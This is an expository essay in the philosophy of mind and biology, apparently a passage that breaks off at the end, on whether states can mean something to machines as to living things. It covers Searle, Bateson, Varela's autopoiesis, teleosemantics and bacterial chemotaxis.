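# Whether differences can mean something to a machine as they do to a living thing: the argument from self-organisation

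## The question and the terms it needs

When a room gets cold, a thermostat closes a circuit that turns on the heating. When a bacterium such as *Escherichia coli* detects more sugar around it than a moment before, it tends to keep swimming in the same direction. Both detect a difference and respond to it. What, if anything, separates them?

One answer comes from theoretical biology. The Chilean biologist Francisco Varela (1946–2001) and the researchers who took up his work under the name of enactivism hold that the sugar means something to the bacterium because it affects whether the bacterium goes on producing itself, while the temperature of the room means something only to the people who live in it. This claim is part of an older dispute in the philosophy of mind about how a physical thing can have states that are about anything, and whether a machine could have them. The argument also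 draws on information theory and the study of self-organising systems, and people in these fields use some of the same words, above all "information", in different senses.

### Borrowed aboutness

Philosophers call aboutness intentionality. In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) point out that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. The word comes from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it should not be confused with "intention" in the everyday sense. Most of the later argument takes for granted the definition John Searle (1980) gives in *Minds, brains, and programs*, that intentionality is the feature of certain mental states by which they are directed at objects and states of affairs in the world. Beliefs and desires have this feature, but anxiety with no particular object does not.

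A state can be about something that does not exist, whereas nobody can sit next to a person who does not exist. People have believed in Poseidon, and that belief differs from children's belief in Santa Claus. So whatever makes a state about something must allow the state to be wrong. Anyone who says that a state inside a bacterium is about sugar must explain what makes it a mistake when something else triggers the same state.

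Derived intentionality is the aboutness a thing has only because of how people use or interpret it. The ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon because people who know of him use them that way. Dennett and Haugeland extend the example to an encyclopedia, and then to an encyclopedia on a computer that answers typed questions. A naive user might mistake the computer version for a person, but it is still a tool, and its entries are about things only because of what its users do with them. Intrinsic intentionality is aboutness that does not depend on a user or interpreter. Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, calls it original intentionality and compares the derived kind to that of smoke signals and writing.

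Not everyone accepts the distinction. Dennett and Haugeland call the encyclopedia story a persuasive theme that is "not really an argument", and they think the most promising approach is to deny that thoughts have any special, unborrowed kind of meaning. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) replies to Dennett's case against original intentionality and concludes that the case fails for the contents of thoughts. If Dennett is right, the thermostat and the bacterium can't differ in whether their meaning is borrowed, and any difference between them has to be of some other kind.

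### Searle's room, and what he thinks brains have

Searle accepts the distinction and argues that computers have only the borrowed kind. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rulebook in English for matching some shapes with others. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to pass symbols back. Unknown to him, the symbols coming in are questions about a story, and the ones he returns are answers as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

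Two replies from defenders of machine understanding matter for robots and organisms. One is that the whole room understands, even if the man in it doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, and he would still know no Chinese. That answer assumes that a system inside the man can understand nothing that he doesn't, which his opponents deny. The other reply is to give the computer a body with a camera and motors. Searle then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols now come from the camera and some of those he hands out drive the legs, but he doesn't know this, and he is still only matching shapes. He also points out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough, since the reply adds causal contact with the world.

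Searle says a Chinese speaker has something the man in the room lacks, a brain with the right causal powers. He treats intentionality as a biological phenomenon, as likely to depend on its particular biochemistry as lactation or photosynthesis. He allows that Martians made of other stuff might have it, as might an artefact that duplicated the relevant causes in the brain, and he treats both as empirical questions. But he never identifies the powers, and self-maintenance plays no part in his account. His examples of things that plainly understand nothing include the stomach, which is living tissue, as well as the thermostat, "that hunk of metal on the wall". So being alive is not enough for Searle, and nothing in his paper implies that a bacterium has intentionality. Anyone who cites the Chinese room in support of Varela can use it to argue that no program suffices, but needs a separate argument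 that self-maintenance makes differences meaningful.

Searle had argued that symbols have no meaning of their own. About ten years later, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he argued that nothing in the physics makes them symbols either, since a voltage counts as a 1 only because someone treats it as a 1. On a loose enough definition of computing, he said, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in it matched the structure of the program. He allowed that a stricter definition might exclude the wall, but he thought that being a symbol would still depend on an observer. Preston, discussing the argument, explains that "intrinsic" in this debate means independent of any observer. Searle treats thermostats differently from computers, because thermostats are defined by a physical effect, which needs nobody to interpret it. On his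 view, a thermostat really does regulate, and only the aboutness belongs to its users.

In his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he still grounded the derived meaning of words in the more basic, intrinsic intentionality of the mind or brain, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

### Counting bits

It would be convenient to skip all this and just measure the information. The standard way to do so comes from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, in which information is a reduction of uncertainty. Suppose that an animal's food lies in one of five places, each equally likely. The uncertainty is log2 5 = 2.32 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. A perfect sensor removes all of it. Now suppose that the sensor names the right place 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other four at random, so that each wrong place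 has a 5% chance. After a reading, the uncertainty that remains is

$$-0.8\log_2 0.8 \;-\; 4 \times 0.05\log_2 0.05 \;=\; 0.26 + 0.86 \;=\; 1.12 \text{ bits.}$$

The sensor's reading reduces uncertainty about the position of the food by 2.32 − 1.12 = 1.20 bits, which is the mutual information between the reading and the position.

Suppose we rewire the sensor to indicate the next place round the circle, so that it indicates place 2 when it would have indicated place 1. It is now right one time in twenty, but the mutual information is still 1.20 bits. It is also 1.20 bits if we replace the food with poison. Mutual information is symmetrical, so the food's position carries 1.20 bits about the sensor, though nobody thinks that the food is about the sensor. The measure doesn't distinguish a true reading from a false one, and it doesn't depend on whether the reading is good or bad for anyone.

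In an exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi say that in Shannon's theory, a signal's meaning depends on the observer. Searle goes further in his reply, saying that all the information in a phone or a light sensor is relative to an observer. As a claim about correlation, that seems too strong. Someone has to choose which variables to measure, but once they have, the sensor and the food go on varying together whether or not anyone is looking. But the correlation lacks content. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson defined information as a difference that makes a difference. His definition adds an effect to the correlation but leaves open whether the effect matters to the thing affected.

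### Order that arises, and things that make themselves

Varela proposes that some systems supply the meaning that the bit count leaves out, because of how they are organised. He has in mind a narrower kind of organisation than the word "self-organisation" suggests.

In self-organisation, ordered structure arises from local interactions with no outside or central controller. For example, when a shallow pan of oil is heated evenly from below past a certain point, the oil forms a regular pattern of circulating cells. The pattern comes from many local movements, as hot oil rises and cool oil sinks. A candle flame is another example. Its heat melts the wax, the wick draws the wax up, and the wax vaporises and burns, which supplies more heat. The flame keeps its shape while the matter in it constantly changes.

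The embryologist Paul Weiss called a collection of parts a system if the whole varies much less than the sum of its parts' variations. *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology* (Bich and Arnellos, 2012) sets his work beside Varela's. The flame and the convection cell both seem to meet Weiss's standard, but the convection cell does not make the oil that circulates in it. The flame is a less clear case because it produces the vapour it burns, but it uses up wax and wick that it did not make, and it builds no boundary to hold itself together.

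A living cell does both jobs. Varela (1997), in *Patterns of Life*, calls its organisation autopoiesis, or self-production, and defines it as a network of processes that produce components, where the components

- continuously regenerate the network that produces them, and
- make the system a distinct unit in the domain where it exists.

In a bacterium, enzymes build the molecules of the membrane, the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting apart, and the network replaces both as they wear out. Varela treats autopoiesis as one kind of self-organisation, so a flame and a cell are both self-organising, but only the cell is autopoietic. He agrees that a cell, like a flame, depends on a flow of matter and energy, but thinks that describing it only in those terms misses the circular process that makes it an individual.

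Bich and Arnellos distinguish theories about how fixed components change state from theories about how the components themselves are transformed. In a machine such as an old thermostat, the metal strip can bend and straighten for twenty years and remain the same strip, whereas a bacterium has to keep remaking its parts to have any states to change.

Enactive writers use three further terms to describe such systems. *Operational closure* is the property of a network whose processes each depend on, and help to bring about, other processes in the same network. The heart pumps oxygen to the breathing muscles, which draw in the oxygen the heart needs. A closed network can still depend on its surroundings, as the body does for air. *Precariousness* is the condition of a system whose processes would each run down without the rest. If circulation stops, the heart muscle itself begins to die within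 the hour, whereas a thermostat can still work after a year in a drawer. Bich and Arnellos make the closely related argument that autopoiesis necessarily involves intrinsic instability. *Viability* is the range of conditions within which a system continues to exist as the system it is. A person's core temperature can drift a few degrees from 37°C, but the person dies if it goes much further. Varela likewise says that an autopoietic system survives disturbances within a viable range, which differs from system to system, and disappears when they exceed it.

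### Mattering, aboutness and feeling

The question "Does it mean anything to the machine?" can be about whether a state matters to the system, in that the system has something at stake; whether the state is about something; or whether the system feels anything. Haugeland draws nearly the same distinctions when he discusses the suspicion that a perfectly behaved robot would still be a hollow shell. The missing ingredient might be consciousness, original intentionality, or caring, by which he means having a stake in what one says. He isn't convinced by any of these as it stands, because each needs a further test for the inner quality the robot supposedly lacks. He notes that a book pays no attention to what is written in it, but a robot that defended its opinions and changed them in the face of evidence would seem to hold opinions of its own.

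Each of the three can occur without at least one of the others. Carbon monoxide matters a great deal to a sleeping person who has no state that is about it. A belief about a crater on Mars makes no difference to the believer's survival. Objectless anxiety is felt, but by Searle's definition it is about nothing.

Treating these terms as equivalent causes trouble. Tononi's integrated information theory, which Koch also defends, identifies consciousness with a kind of information that a system has from its own perspective, and Tononi has concluded that a simple light sensor has exactly one bit of consciousness. Searle objects in The New York Review of Books that even if someone could define such information without reference to an observer, that would not explain why having it should feel like anything. There is a similar gap between mattering and aboutness. Sugar affects whether a bacterium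 survives, but it takes a further argument to show that some state of the bacterium is about sugar.

Searle would object to separating aboutness from feeling this sharply. In the same reply he says that information is either carried by some agent's conscious experience or relative to an observer. If he is right, a bacterium that feels nothing has no information of its own, and we cannot settle whether something has aboutness until we know whether it is conscious. Varela does not require consciousness. He locates the source of "informational, intentional, or semantic values" in the organism's self-produced identity, and he says explicitly that "identity" carries no mentalistic connotation. His claim should therefore be judged on mattering and aboutness, which are the subject here.

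## The thermostat and the coin detector

Suppose someone sets an old wall thermostat to 65°F on a winter evening. Inside is a strip made of two metals, one of which shrinks more than the other as it cools, so the strip bends as the room gets colder. At, say, 64°F, it touches an electrical contact and the furnace comes on. As the room warms, the strip straightens, and at 66°F it comes away from the contact and the furnace goes off. Heat then leaks out through the walls until the room is back at 64°F and the furnace comes on again. The room's temperature controls the furnace through the strip, and the furnace in turn changes the room's temperature.

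That account of how the device works doesn't mention beliefs, goals or meaning. Some people still find a rudimentary mind in this loop, and others say that whatever meaning it has belongs to the householder, but they agree about every step of the mechanism.

### A difference that makes a difference

In *Form, Substance, and Difference*, a lecture in memory of the language theorist Alfred Korzybski, Bateson (1970) starts from Korzybski's remark that the map is not the territory. He argues that only differences, such as those in altitude or vegetation, get from the territory onto the map. A map of uniform land would show nothing but its edges. A piece of chalk has infinitely many differences in and around it, and nearly all of them affect nobody. Bateson gives the name "information" to the few that affect a sense organ and then have effects further along the nerves, and he defines its elementary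 unit as "a difference which makes a difference".

A difference can be a cause even though it has no location. The difference between a sheet of paper and a wooden lectern is not in the paper, the lectern or the space between them. Something that never happened can also have effects, because it differs from what might have happened. A letter you don't write can get an angry reply, and a tax form you don't send can prompt the tax office to act. The missing letter can't supply energy for the reply, so the energy has to come from the person replying.

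Bateson (1972), in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, makes the same point by comparing a kicked stone with a kicked dog. The stone moves with energy from the kick, but the dog moves with energy from its own metabolism, and how far it runs may have little to do with how hard the kick was.

Like the dog, the thermostat responds with energy that the stimulus doesn't supply. The bending strip contributes practically nothing to the furnace's heat, and a room that is losing energy triggers a release of energy. Bateson (1979), in *Mind and Nature*, accepts this, and counts taps, switches and relays among the cases where nonliving things roughly imitate what living things do all the time. So the energy of the response can't be what separates the bacterium from the thermostat. The source of that energy might matter, but it probably isn't enough to explain the difference. The dog digests its own food,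 while a gas company pipes fuel to the furnace. But an engineer could give a heating system its own solar panel, and the cold would probably still mean nothing to it.

Bateson lists four minimal characteristics of a mind. It must operate with differences, pass them round closed loops, get much of the energy for its responses from the parts that respond, and either correct itself or run away in one direction. A thermostat, a furnace and a room together have all four, as does a steam engine with a governor that cuts the fuel as the engine speeds up. In the Korzybski lecture, Bateson calls such a loop the simplest unit of mind. He also credits it with a kind of memory, because what the governor does now depends partly on what it did one trip round the loop ago.

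Bateson attributes mental characteristics to the whole loop because the whole loop corrects itself. When a man fells a tree with an axe, each stroke depends on the shape of the cut left by the last. Differences in the face of the tree lead to differences in the man's retina, then in his brain, his muscles, the flight of the axe, and the face of the tree again. The self-correcting system therefore includes the tree and the axe as well as the man's eyes, brain and muscles.

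This is why Bateson denies that a computer thinks. He holds that the man, the computer and the environment think together as one system, and he regards the lines between them as artificial. A computer mainly turns differences in its input into differences in its output, which is only an arc of a circuit that also runs through a person and the world. But he makes an exception for a computer that controls its own temperature, with a thermometer and a fan for example, which he says is "doing some simple thinking within itself". By his criteria, whatever the box is made of, the cooling system thinks and the processor doesn't, because only the cooling loop closes inside the box.

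Who or what is the difference for, then? Bateson doesn't think that a mind has fixed limits. He asks whether a blind man's self begins at the handle of his stick, at the tip, or halfway up, and calls these nonsense questions. He thinks the boundary should be drawn so that it doesn't cut any pathway needed to explain the behaviour in question. The stick and the street are part of the system while the man is walking, but not when he sits down to lunch. The limits therefore depend on what someone wants to explain, whereas in Varela's account a cell draws its own limits, whether or not a biologist has asked about it.

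Bateson's famous phrase is ambiguous, because to "make a difference" can mean to have an effect or to matter. The first sense requires only that the cold affects the strip and the strip affects the furnace. The second requires someone or something for which the cold is good or bad, and the obvious candidate is the person shivering in the room. A computer scientist can therefore quote Bateson accurately in support of the view that machines process information in the same sense as animals do, and an enactivist can quote the same words and add "to the system's own survival".

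Susan Oyama took up the phrase in *The Ontogeny of Information* (1985), a book about how organisms develop. She argues that genes do not contain the information for building an organism before development begins. In her view, what a difference does depends on the system it acts on and on that system's state. For example, a few degrees' difference in nest temperature determines whether the eggs of many turtles hatch as males or females, whereas in chickens the chromosomes determine sex. This makes information relative to a developing organism, which is part of what Varela wants. But he also wants the difference to be good or bad for the organism. That needs another premise, because the temperature difference can change a turtle's sex without leaving the turtle worse off.

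### Three beliefs and a knob

The computer scientist John McCarthy is more generous to machines. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argues that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs, intentions and wants to them, if we do so conservatively, and that we sometimes have to do so to express what we know about a machine's state. He ascribes only three possible beliefs to a thermostat: that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. According to a programmer's summary of the paper in *7 John McCarthy Papers in 7 Weeks* (2012), the thermostat also has a goal, which is that the room should be OK.

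McCarthy's reason is practical. We ascribe beliefs to other people because it helps us predict what they will do and how our actions will affect them, and the same reason can apply to machines. He prefers to take mental qualities one at a time, because a definition of mind that included most human qualities would rule out every existing machine and teach us nothing. He admits that nobody needs to talk about beliefs to understand a thermostat, but he compares leaving out such easy cases to starting the number system at two, on the grounds that you can't count nothing and needn't count a single thing. Mathematicians found that the system works better with zero and one included.

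The usual reply is that the goal doesn't belong to the thermostat. If someone turns the knob from 65°F to 70°F, a room at 67°F goes from warm enough to too cold, though the room hasn't changed and things haven't gone any better or worse for the thermostat. If an electrician wires the thermostat backwards, so that it lights the furnace when the room is warm, the house keeps getting hotter. (Bateson describes a governor with the same fault, which speeds up the engine until something breaks or the fuel pipe can deliver no more.) The householder will call the wiring a mistake, but it is hard to find anything in the loop itself that makes one wiring right and the other wrong.

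McCarthy can accept all of this. His test is whether ascribing the beliefs is useful, and it is just as useful if the householder chose the goal. But for the same reason, his test can't show that the thermostat differs from the bacterium. Ascribing two beliefs to the bacterium, "getting better" and "getting worse", would be just as useful.

The reply also needs more than the fact that somebody else chose the set point. Bateson traces control of the thermostat back to the householder, who turns the knob after feeling cold for some time, and then to the genetics and training that shape the householder's own threshold. That threshold might change after a hard winter outdoors, or on becoming a soldier or a monk. Nobody chose 37°C as their body temperature either. If a set point is borrowed whenever it comes from outside, then people's are borrowed too. It also wouldn't help much if a machine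 could adjust itself, because W. Ross Ashby's homeostat changed its own settings in the 1940s, and it isn't obvious that it had anything to lose.

So the reply works better if it is about who is harmed when the temperature misses the set point, because the householder can die of cold and the thermostat can't. That is close to Varela's view. Dennett also follows the chain of control upwards, but he concludes that people and thermostats are in the same position.

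### A coin detector goes to Panama

In the mid-1980s Dennett suggested to the philosopher Jerry Fodor and some others that they begin a discussion of misrepresentation with a simple case, a vending machine that accepts a metal slug as a coin. Fodor answered that the case was irrelevant because Searle was right that artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett's 1987 essay on evolution and error argues that the case is relevant because people are in the same position as the vending machine.

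The machine sells soft drinks in the United States, and Dennett calls its coin detector a "two-bitser", after the slang name for a quarter. When a customer puts in a quarter, the detector goes into a physical state, Q, and accepts the coin. Some slugs also put it into Q, for ordinary physical reasons, and sometimes it rejects a good quarter. These count as mistakes because the machine's designers, owners and users want it to detect quarters. Judged by its mechanism alone, it could equally well be a detector of quarters-or-slugs, and accepting a slug would then be correct.

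Somebody ships the machine to Panama. For years American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines can't distinguish them. A quarter-balboa therefore puts the detector into the same physical state as a quarter did in the US. But in Panama that state means a quarter-balboa has gone in, and a US quarter now counts as a slug. Accepting a US quarter is now an error, although no part of the mechanism has changed.

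Dennett, following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, says that exactly when the meaning changes depends on why the machine is in Panama. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise holder chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, then it detects them correctly from the first coin. If it got there by accident, the first coin means nothing, though the machine may soon acquire a new function when somebody notices what it is good for. It doesn't matter whether anyone remembered to reset a counter that had been adding up quarters for ten years.

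Searle and Fodor could agree with all of that, because for them it is only a question of how to talk about artefacts. Dennett's next step is harder for them to accept. He imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can get there only by hibernating for four hundred years. The sleeper's capsule will need power and protection, so the sleeper builds a giant robot around it that can find energy, avoid danger, and compete or cooperate with other people's robots. The robot has to form its own plans during the hibernation, and some of them may turn out badly for the sleeper. If artefacts can have only derived intentionality, the robot's states are about things only because of the job it was built to do. But Richard Dawkins describes human beings as survival machines for their genes. Dennett argues that if the robot's states get their meaning from the sleeper's purposes, ours get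 theirs from natural selection in the same way, so a shopping list in the head is no more intrinsically about groceries than one on paper.

You can lend a meaning to your robot because you have purposes, but genes and natural selection have none, so it is unclear how they could lend meaning to anything. Dennett sees their lack of purposes as an advantage, because the chain of borrowing has to end somewhere, and if it ended in another mind, we would have to explain that mind's meanings too. In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, Dennett credits Darwin with uniting the world of physics with the world of meaning and purpose. Evolution can produce a perfect and beautiful machine without anything that knows how to make one.

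But this answer changes what "derived" means. Words on a page are about things because of people's thoughts, whereas natural selection involves no thoughts. If a state in a frog's brain is about flies because of what happened to the frog's ancestors, what it is about doesn't depend on any user or interpreter, so its intentionality is intrinsic by the usual definition. One can therefore accept Dennett's account of where human meaning came from without accepting that it is derived in the way a book's is.

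Dennett's argument about indeterminacy is harder to answer. Suppose someone takes a man called Jones, without his knowledge, to a planet with animals that only a trained biologist could tell from horses. Jones sees one and thinks, "There's a horse." Is he making a mistake about horses, or having his first true thought about the local animal? Believers in original intentionality think he must be doing one or the other, even if nobody can find out which. Dennett thinks that if two interpretations fit everything about the history and use of Jones's mental state equally well, there is no further fact to discover, because natural selection left no record of what each part is for.

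### Meaning from past success

Millikan agrees with Dennett that history fixes meaning, and the philosopher Fred Dretske does too, in a different way. But both look for functions that organisms have regardless of what anyone thinks about them, rather than just a convenient way of talking. Theories of this kind are called teleosemantics.

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Only the pumping helped animals with hearts to survive and reproduce, so pumping is the heart's function and the noise is a side effect. The basic idea of Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) is that a part's function is whatever its predecessors did that explains why parts of that kind still exist. A part can have a function that it rarely performs. The function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, though nearly all of them fail to do so. This account also explains why a heart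 that stops pumping is failing at something, while a stone that doesn't pump blood isn't.

Selected-function theorists explain meaning in the same way. A frog snaps at small dark things that move across its field of view, and it will swallow a lead pellet if an experimenter tosses it one. We can't use correlation to decide whether the signal from its eye is then false, because the signal occurs with both flies and pellets, and we can always say that it means "fly or pellet" and was therefore true. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Selected-function theorists answer that the signal is false when a pellet causes it, because the frog's ancestors were nourished by flies and never by pellets. More generally, a state means that some condition holds if responding to the state under that condition produced the benefits for which selection kept the mechanism. The state is in error when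 it occurs without that condition.

Millikan explains a signal's meaning mainly by what uses the signal, while other theories explain it by what causes the signal. Beavers slap the water with their tails when something alarms them, and other beavers dive for safety. Even if nine slaps in ten were false alarms, a slap would still mean danger, because only the dives that took a beaver away from real danger explain why beavers dive when they hear a slap. A theory that identified meaning with the most frequent cause would imply that the slap means something harmless, such as a falling branch.

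Dretske starts from the way one thing indicates another. A doorbell's ringing indicates that somebody is pressing the button, provided that the circuit is sound. If a short circuit causes the ringing, it doesn't indicate this. So indication can't be false, and misrepresentation requires something that has the function of indicating. We give the doorbell that function. Dretske thinks learning can give it to states inside an animal. If a state comes to control an animal's movements because it indicates food, it acquires the function of indicating food, and from then on it can misrepresent. He told Dennett that one could in principle build an artefact that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it at the moment of its creation. People now ask whether trained neural networks have acquired it.

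Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when it can be false, and that any such line is arbitrary. The account also leaves innate states without meaning, such as those that lead a newly hatched cuckoo to roll the other eggs out of the nest. Dretske accepted this and denied that there are innate beliefs. Dennett replied that if learning can give a state its function in one lifetime, natural selection can do the same over the lifetime of a species, and it is hard to see why only the shorter process should count.

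The theory has more trouble explaining how precisely history fixes a meaning. Some bacteria contain magnets that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes down towards the north, so bacteria that follow it swim down, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. Dretske describes the magnets as indicating magnetic north. Millikan thinks they represent the direction of water with little oxygen, because swimming is useless to the bacteria unless it leads there. If a bar magnet held over the bacteria makes them swim up to their deaths, their own magnets have misrepresented the safe direction on Millikan's account, but may still be tracking the local field correctly. Dennett would say that both descriptions are useful and that nothing in the history of the bacteria makes only one of them correct.

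Even with this problem unsolved, the theory distinguishes the thermostat from the bacterium without appealing to self-production. A thermostat that lights the furnace in a heatwave is malfunctioning, but only because people made it to do something else. The functions of the bacterium's parts don't depend on anyone's intentions.

### Swampman

The best-known objection comes from a story that Donald Davidson told in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree near Davidson in a swamp, reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy. Nobody can tell the difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If meaning depends on selection or learning, none of its thoughts is about anything,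 and its heart doesn't have the function of pumping blood. Many philosophers find this absurd, because when Swampman steps out of the way of a bus, the natural explanation is that it believes a bus is coming.

Davidson himself didn't think that Swampman had thoughts. He said it couldn't recognise friends it had never met, or mean anything by the word "house", which it had never learned. Millikan accepts a similar conclusion. Dretske tries to make it easier to accept with a story in which lightning in a junkyard creates an exact replica of his old Toyota, which has a broken fuel gauge. The needle in the replica doesn't move either, but the replica's gauge isn't broken, because it was never supposed to show how much fuel there was. Most people will probably agree about the car. But a fuel gauge gets its function from car makers and drivers, so the agreement may only show what we think about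 artefacts.

David Papineau has a better reply. He says the theory is a claim about what beliefs have turned out to be, like the claim that water is H2O, rather than an analysis of our everyday concept of belief. We can imagine a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different composition, and this doesn't refute chemistry. In the same way, being able to imagine Swampman doesn't refute a theory about actual believers. This answers the objection if it rests only on what we can imagine, but some people worry about causes. Davidson and Swampman have the same brain states, which move their bodies in the same way, so it is puzzling that only one of them acts on beliefs. Dennett thinks such an improbable creature has nothing to teach us. He may be right about the lightning, but that doesn't answer the question about causes.

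On Dretske's theory, Swampman would start without beliefs but would begin learning at once. Oddly, its beliefs would then form one after another over the following days and weeks, without Swampman or its friends noticing anything.

The disagreement with Varela is easier to see if the lightning makes a replica of a single bacterium, which takes in sugar and keeps itself going. If meaning comes from self-production, the sugar matters to the replica immediately, because only the cell's present organisation counts. On the selected-function theory, the replica's receptors have no function yet, and the sugar can't mean anything to it until selection has acted on its descendants. A virus particle is the opposite case. A long history of selection has given its surface proteins the function of attaching it to a host cell, but outside a cell it doesn't produce or repair anything.

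Almost every living thing has both the history and the organisation, but the two views give different accounts of what it is for something to go wrong. The frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake if we judge by what its ancestors ate. The mistake is harder to find if we look only at the frog's present organisation, because one small pellet may do a healthy frog no noticeable harm. The selected-function theorist has more to explain in other cases. While mating, the male redback spider somersaults into the female's fangs, and she often eats him. Selection favours the habit because the males that she eats tend to father more young. Nothing has gone wrong by the standard of selected function, although the spider has died.

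## How a bacterium finds sugar

A bacterium's receptors may get their functions from what they did for its ancestors or from what they do for the cell now. Either way, we need to know whether they respond to the sugar itself or to the energy the cell gets from it. Until the late 1960s many biologists believed it was the energy. Evidence since then supports both answers, for different chemicals and different species.

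### Runs and tumbles

An *E. coli* cell is about two micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) long and swims by rotating several thin filaments called flagella. When the motors at their bases turn counter-clockwise, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a nearly straight line, called a run. When motors turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles, ending up pointing in a roughly random direction. *Chemotaxis 1*, a lecture by Lecuit at the Collège de France, reproduces a track that Howard Berg and Douglas Brown recorded in 1972, in which a cell made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds at an average speed of 21 micrometres a second.

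The cell can't steer, but a run tends to last longer when the cell happens to be swimming towards more of a chemical that attracts it. It therefore travels further towards the source than away from it, and over many runs it drifts closer. Movement up or down a chemical gradient is called chemotaxis.

To lengthen the right runs, the cell has to detect that the concentration is rising. Comparing the concentrations at its two ends would be difficult because the cell is so small. *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Macnab and Koshland, 1972) considers a gradient in which the concentration changes by a factor of about 2.7 every 20 millimetres. Bacteria respond strongly to such a gradient, although the concentrations at the two ends of the cell differ by only one part in 10,000. If the chemical is dilute, a small sample of liquid next to each end might contain 60 molecules,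 and chance would make that number vary by about eight. This random variation is roughly a thousand times larger than the difference to be detected. Berg (1988) adds that swimming always makes a cell absorb more molecules in front than behind, so comparing the two ends would make every direction look favourable.

Alternatively, the bacterium could compare the concentration now with the concentration a little earlier. To test this, Macnab and Koshland needed to change the concentration over time while keeping it the same everywhere in the liquid. They used *Salmonella typhimurium*, a relative of *E. coli*, and the amino acid serine, which attracts it. A pump drove a stream of bacteria and a stream of serine solution through a narrow tube, where a twisted wire mixed them in about a fifth of a second. This took the bacteria from no serine to an even concentration of 0.76 millimolar. Macnab and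 Koshland then photographed them under a lamp that flashed five times a second, so each cell left a dotted track.

When the serine rose suddenly, the cells swam in unusually smooth, straight lines, and after some changes in concentration their normal movement took as long as five minutes to return. When the serine fell suddenly from 1 to 0.24 millimolar, they tumbled frequently and swam erratically, but recovered within about 12 seconds. A cell that compared its two ends would have found no difference and swum normally. Mixing without a change in concentration had no effect, so turbulence didn't cause the response. The level of serine didn't cause it either, because cells swam at about the same speed in 0, 0.01 and 1 millimolar. Two observers who didn't know whether the serine had risen, fallen or stayed the same identified all 15 trials correctly.

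Macnab and Koshland concluded that bacteria have a rudimentary memory, in the sense that they retain and use information about past events. They calculated that if this memory lasted a minute, a cell swimming at 30 micrometres a second could compare points nearly two millimetres apart, and would only have to detect a difference of one part in ten. This overestimated the distance, because a cell that tumbles every second or so doesn't swim straight for a minute. In a one-second run of 21 micrometres, the concentration in their gradient changes by about 0.1%, which is a faint signal but still ten times the difference between the two ends of the cell.

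### From the receptor to the motor

Macnab and Koshland suggested how such a memory might work. The attractant would activate two enzymes, one quickly and one slowly, with opposite effects on some substance that controls the flagella. Biochemists later found a mechanism of this general kind. When the serine around an *E. coli* cell increases,

1. serine binds to the outer part of receptor proteins that span the cell's inner membrane;
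2. the receptors change shape, which makes an enzyme at their inner ends, CheA, less active;
3. CheA therefore attaches fewer phosphate groups to a small protein called CheY, while another protein, CheZ, goes on removing them;
4. CheY makes a motor turn clockwise only when it carries phosphate, so the motors keep turning counter-clockwise and the run continues.

All this takes a fraction of a second. (For some sugars there is an extra step at the start. Galactose, for example, binds to a separate protein between the cell's two membranes, and the pair then attaches to a receptor.)

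Without two more enzymes, CheR and CheB, a cell in a rich broth would hardly ever tumble, and it would be no better at finding richer broth. CheR attaches small chemical groups called methyl groups to the receptors, and CheB removes them. The methyl groups make CheA more active, and active CheA makes CheB work faster. So when serine makes CheA less active, CheB slows down, methyl groups build up on the receptors, and CheA returns to its usual activity even though the serine is still there.

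This slow adjustment serves as the cell's memory. The amount of serine on the receptors reflects the current concentration, while the number of methyl groups reflects the concentration over the last several seconds. CheA's activity depends on the balance between them, so a rising concentration lowers it and a falling concentration raises it. The cell has no separate record of past concentrations for another part to read.

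### A hundredth of a bit per second

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, measured how much information about changes in concentration reaches CheA. They fixed *E. coli* cells in place and repeatedly raised or lowered the concentration of an attractant by 10%, while a fluorescent signal showed how active CheA was in each cell. In the typical cell, the response took about ten seconds to fade. They also measured how much CheA's activity fluctuated at constant concentration, and tracked freely swimming cells to find out what changes in concentration those cells meet.

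The ordinary mutual information between the concentration and the swimming would have been misleading here. A cell's own movement changes the concentration around it, so the two would be correlated even in a cell that didn't respond to the chemical at all. Mattingly and colleagues therefore separated the influence of the signal on the cell from the influence of the cell on the signal, and counted only the first. Their result was

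$$\dot I = 0.22\,g^2 \text{ bits per second},$$

where *g* is the steepness of the gradient per millimetre. In their gentlest gradient *g* was 0.1, which means that the concentration would take 10 millimetres to change by a factor of 2.7, and the formula gives 0.002 bits per second. In the steepest, where *g* was 0.4, it gives 0.035.

These amounts are very small. A cell would need about one bit per run, or roughly one bit per second, to establish before each tumble whether it is going up or down the gradient. A tip about a coin toss provides a hundredth of a bit if such tips are right 56% of the time. Someone who acts on many of these tips will still win more often than they lose. Similarly, a cell can drift up a gradient by being slightly more likely to keep going when the concentration is rising.

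Mattingly and colleagues also derived the fastest possible climb for a given information rate:

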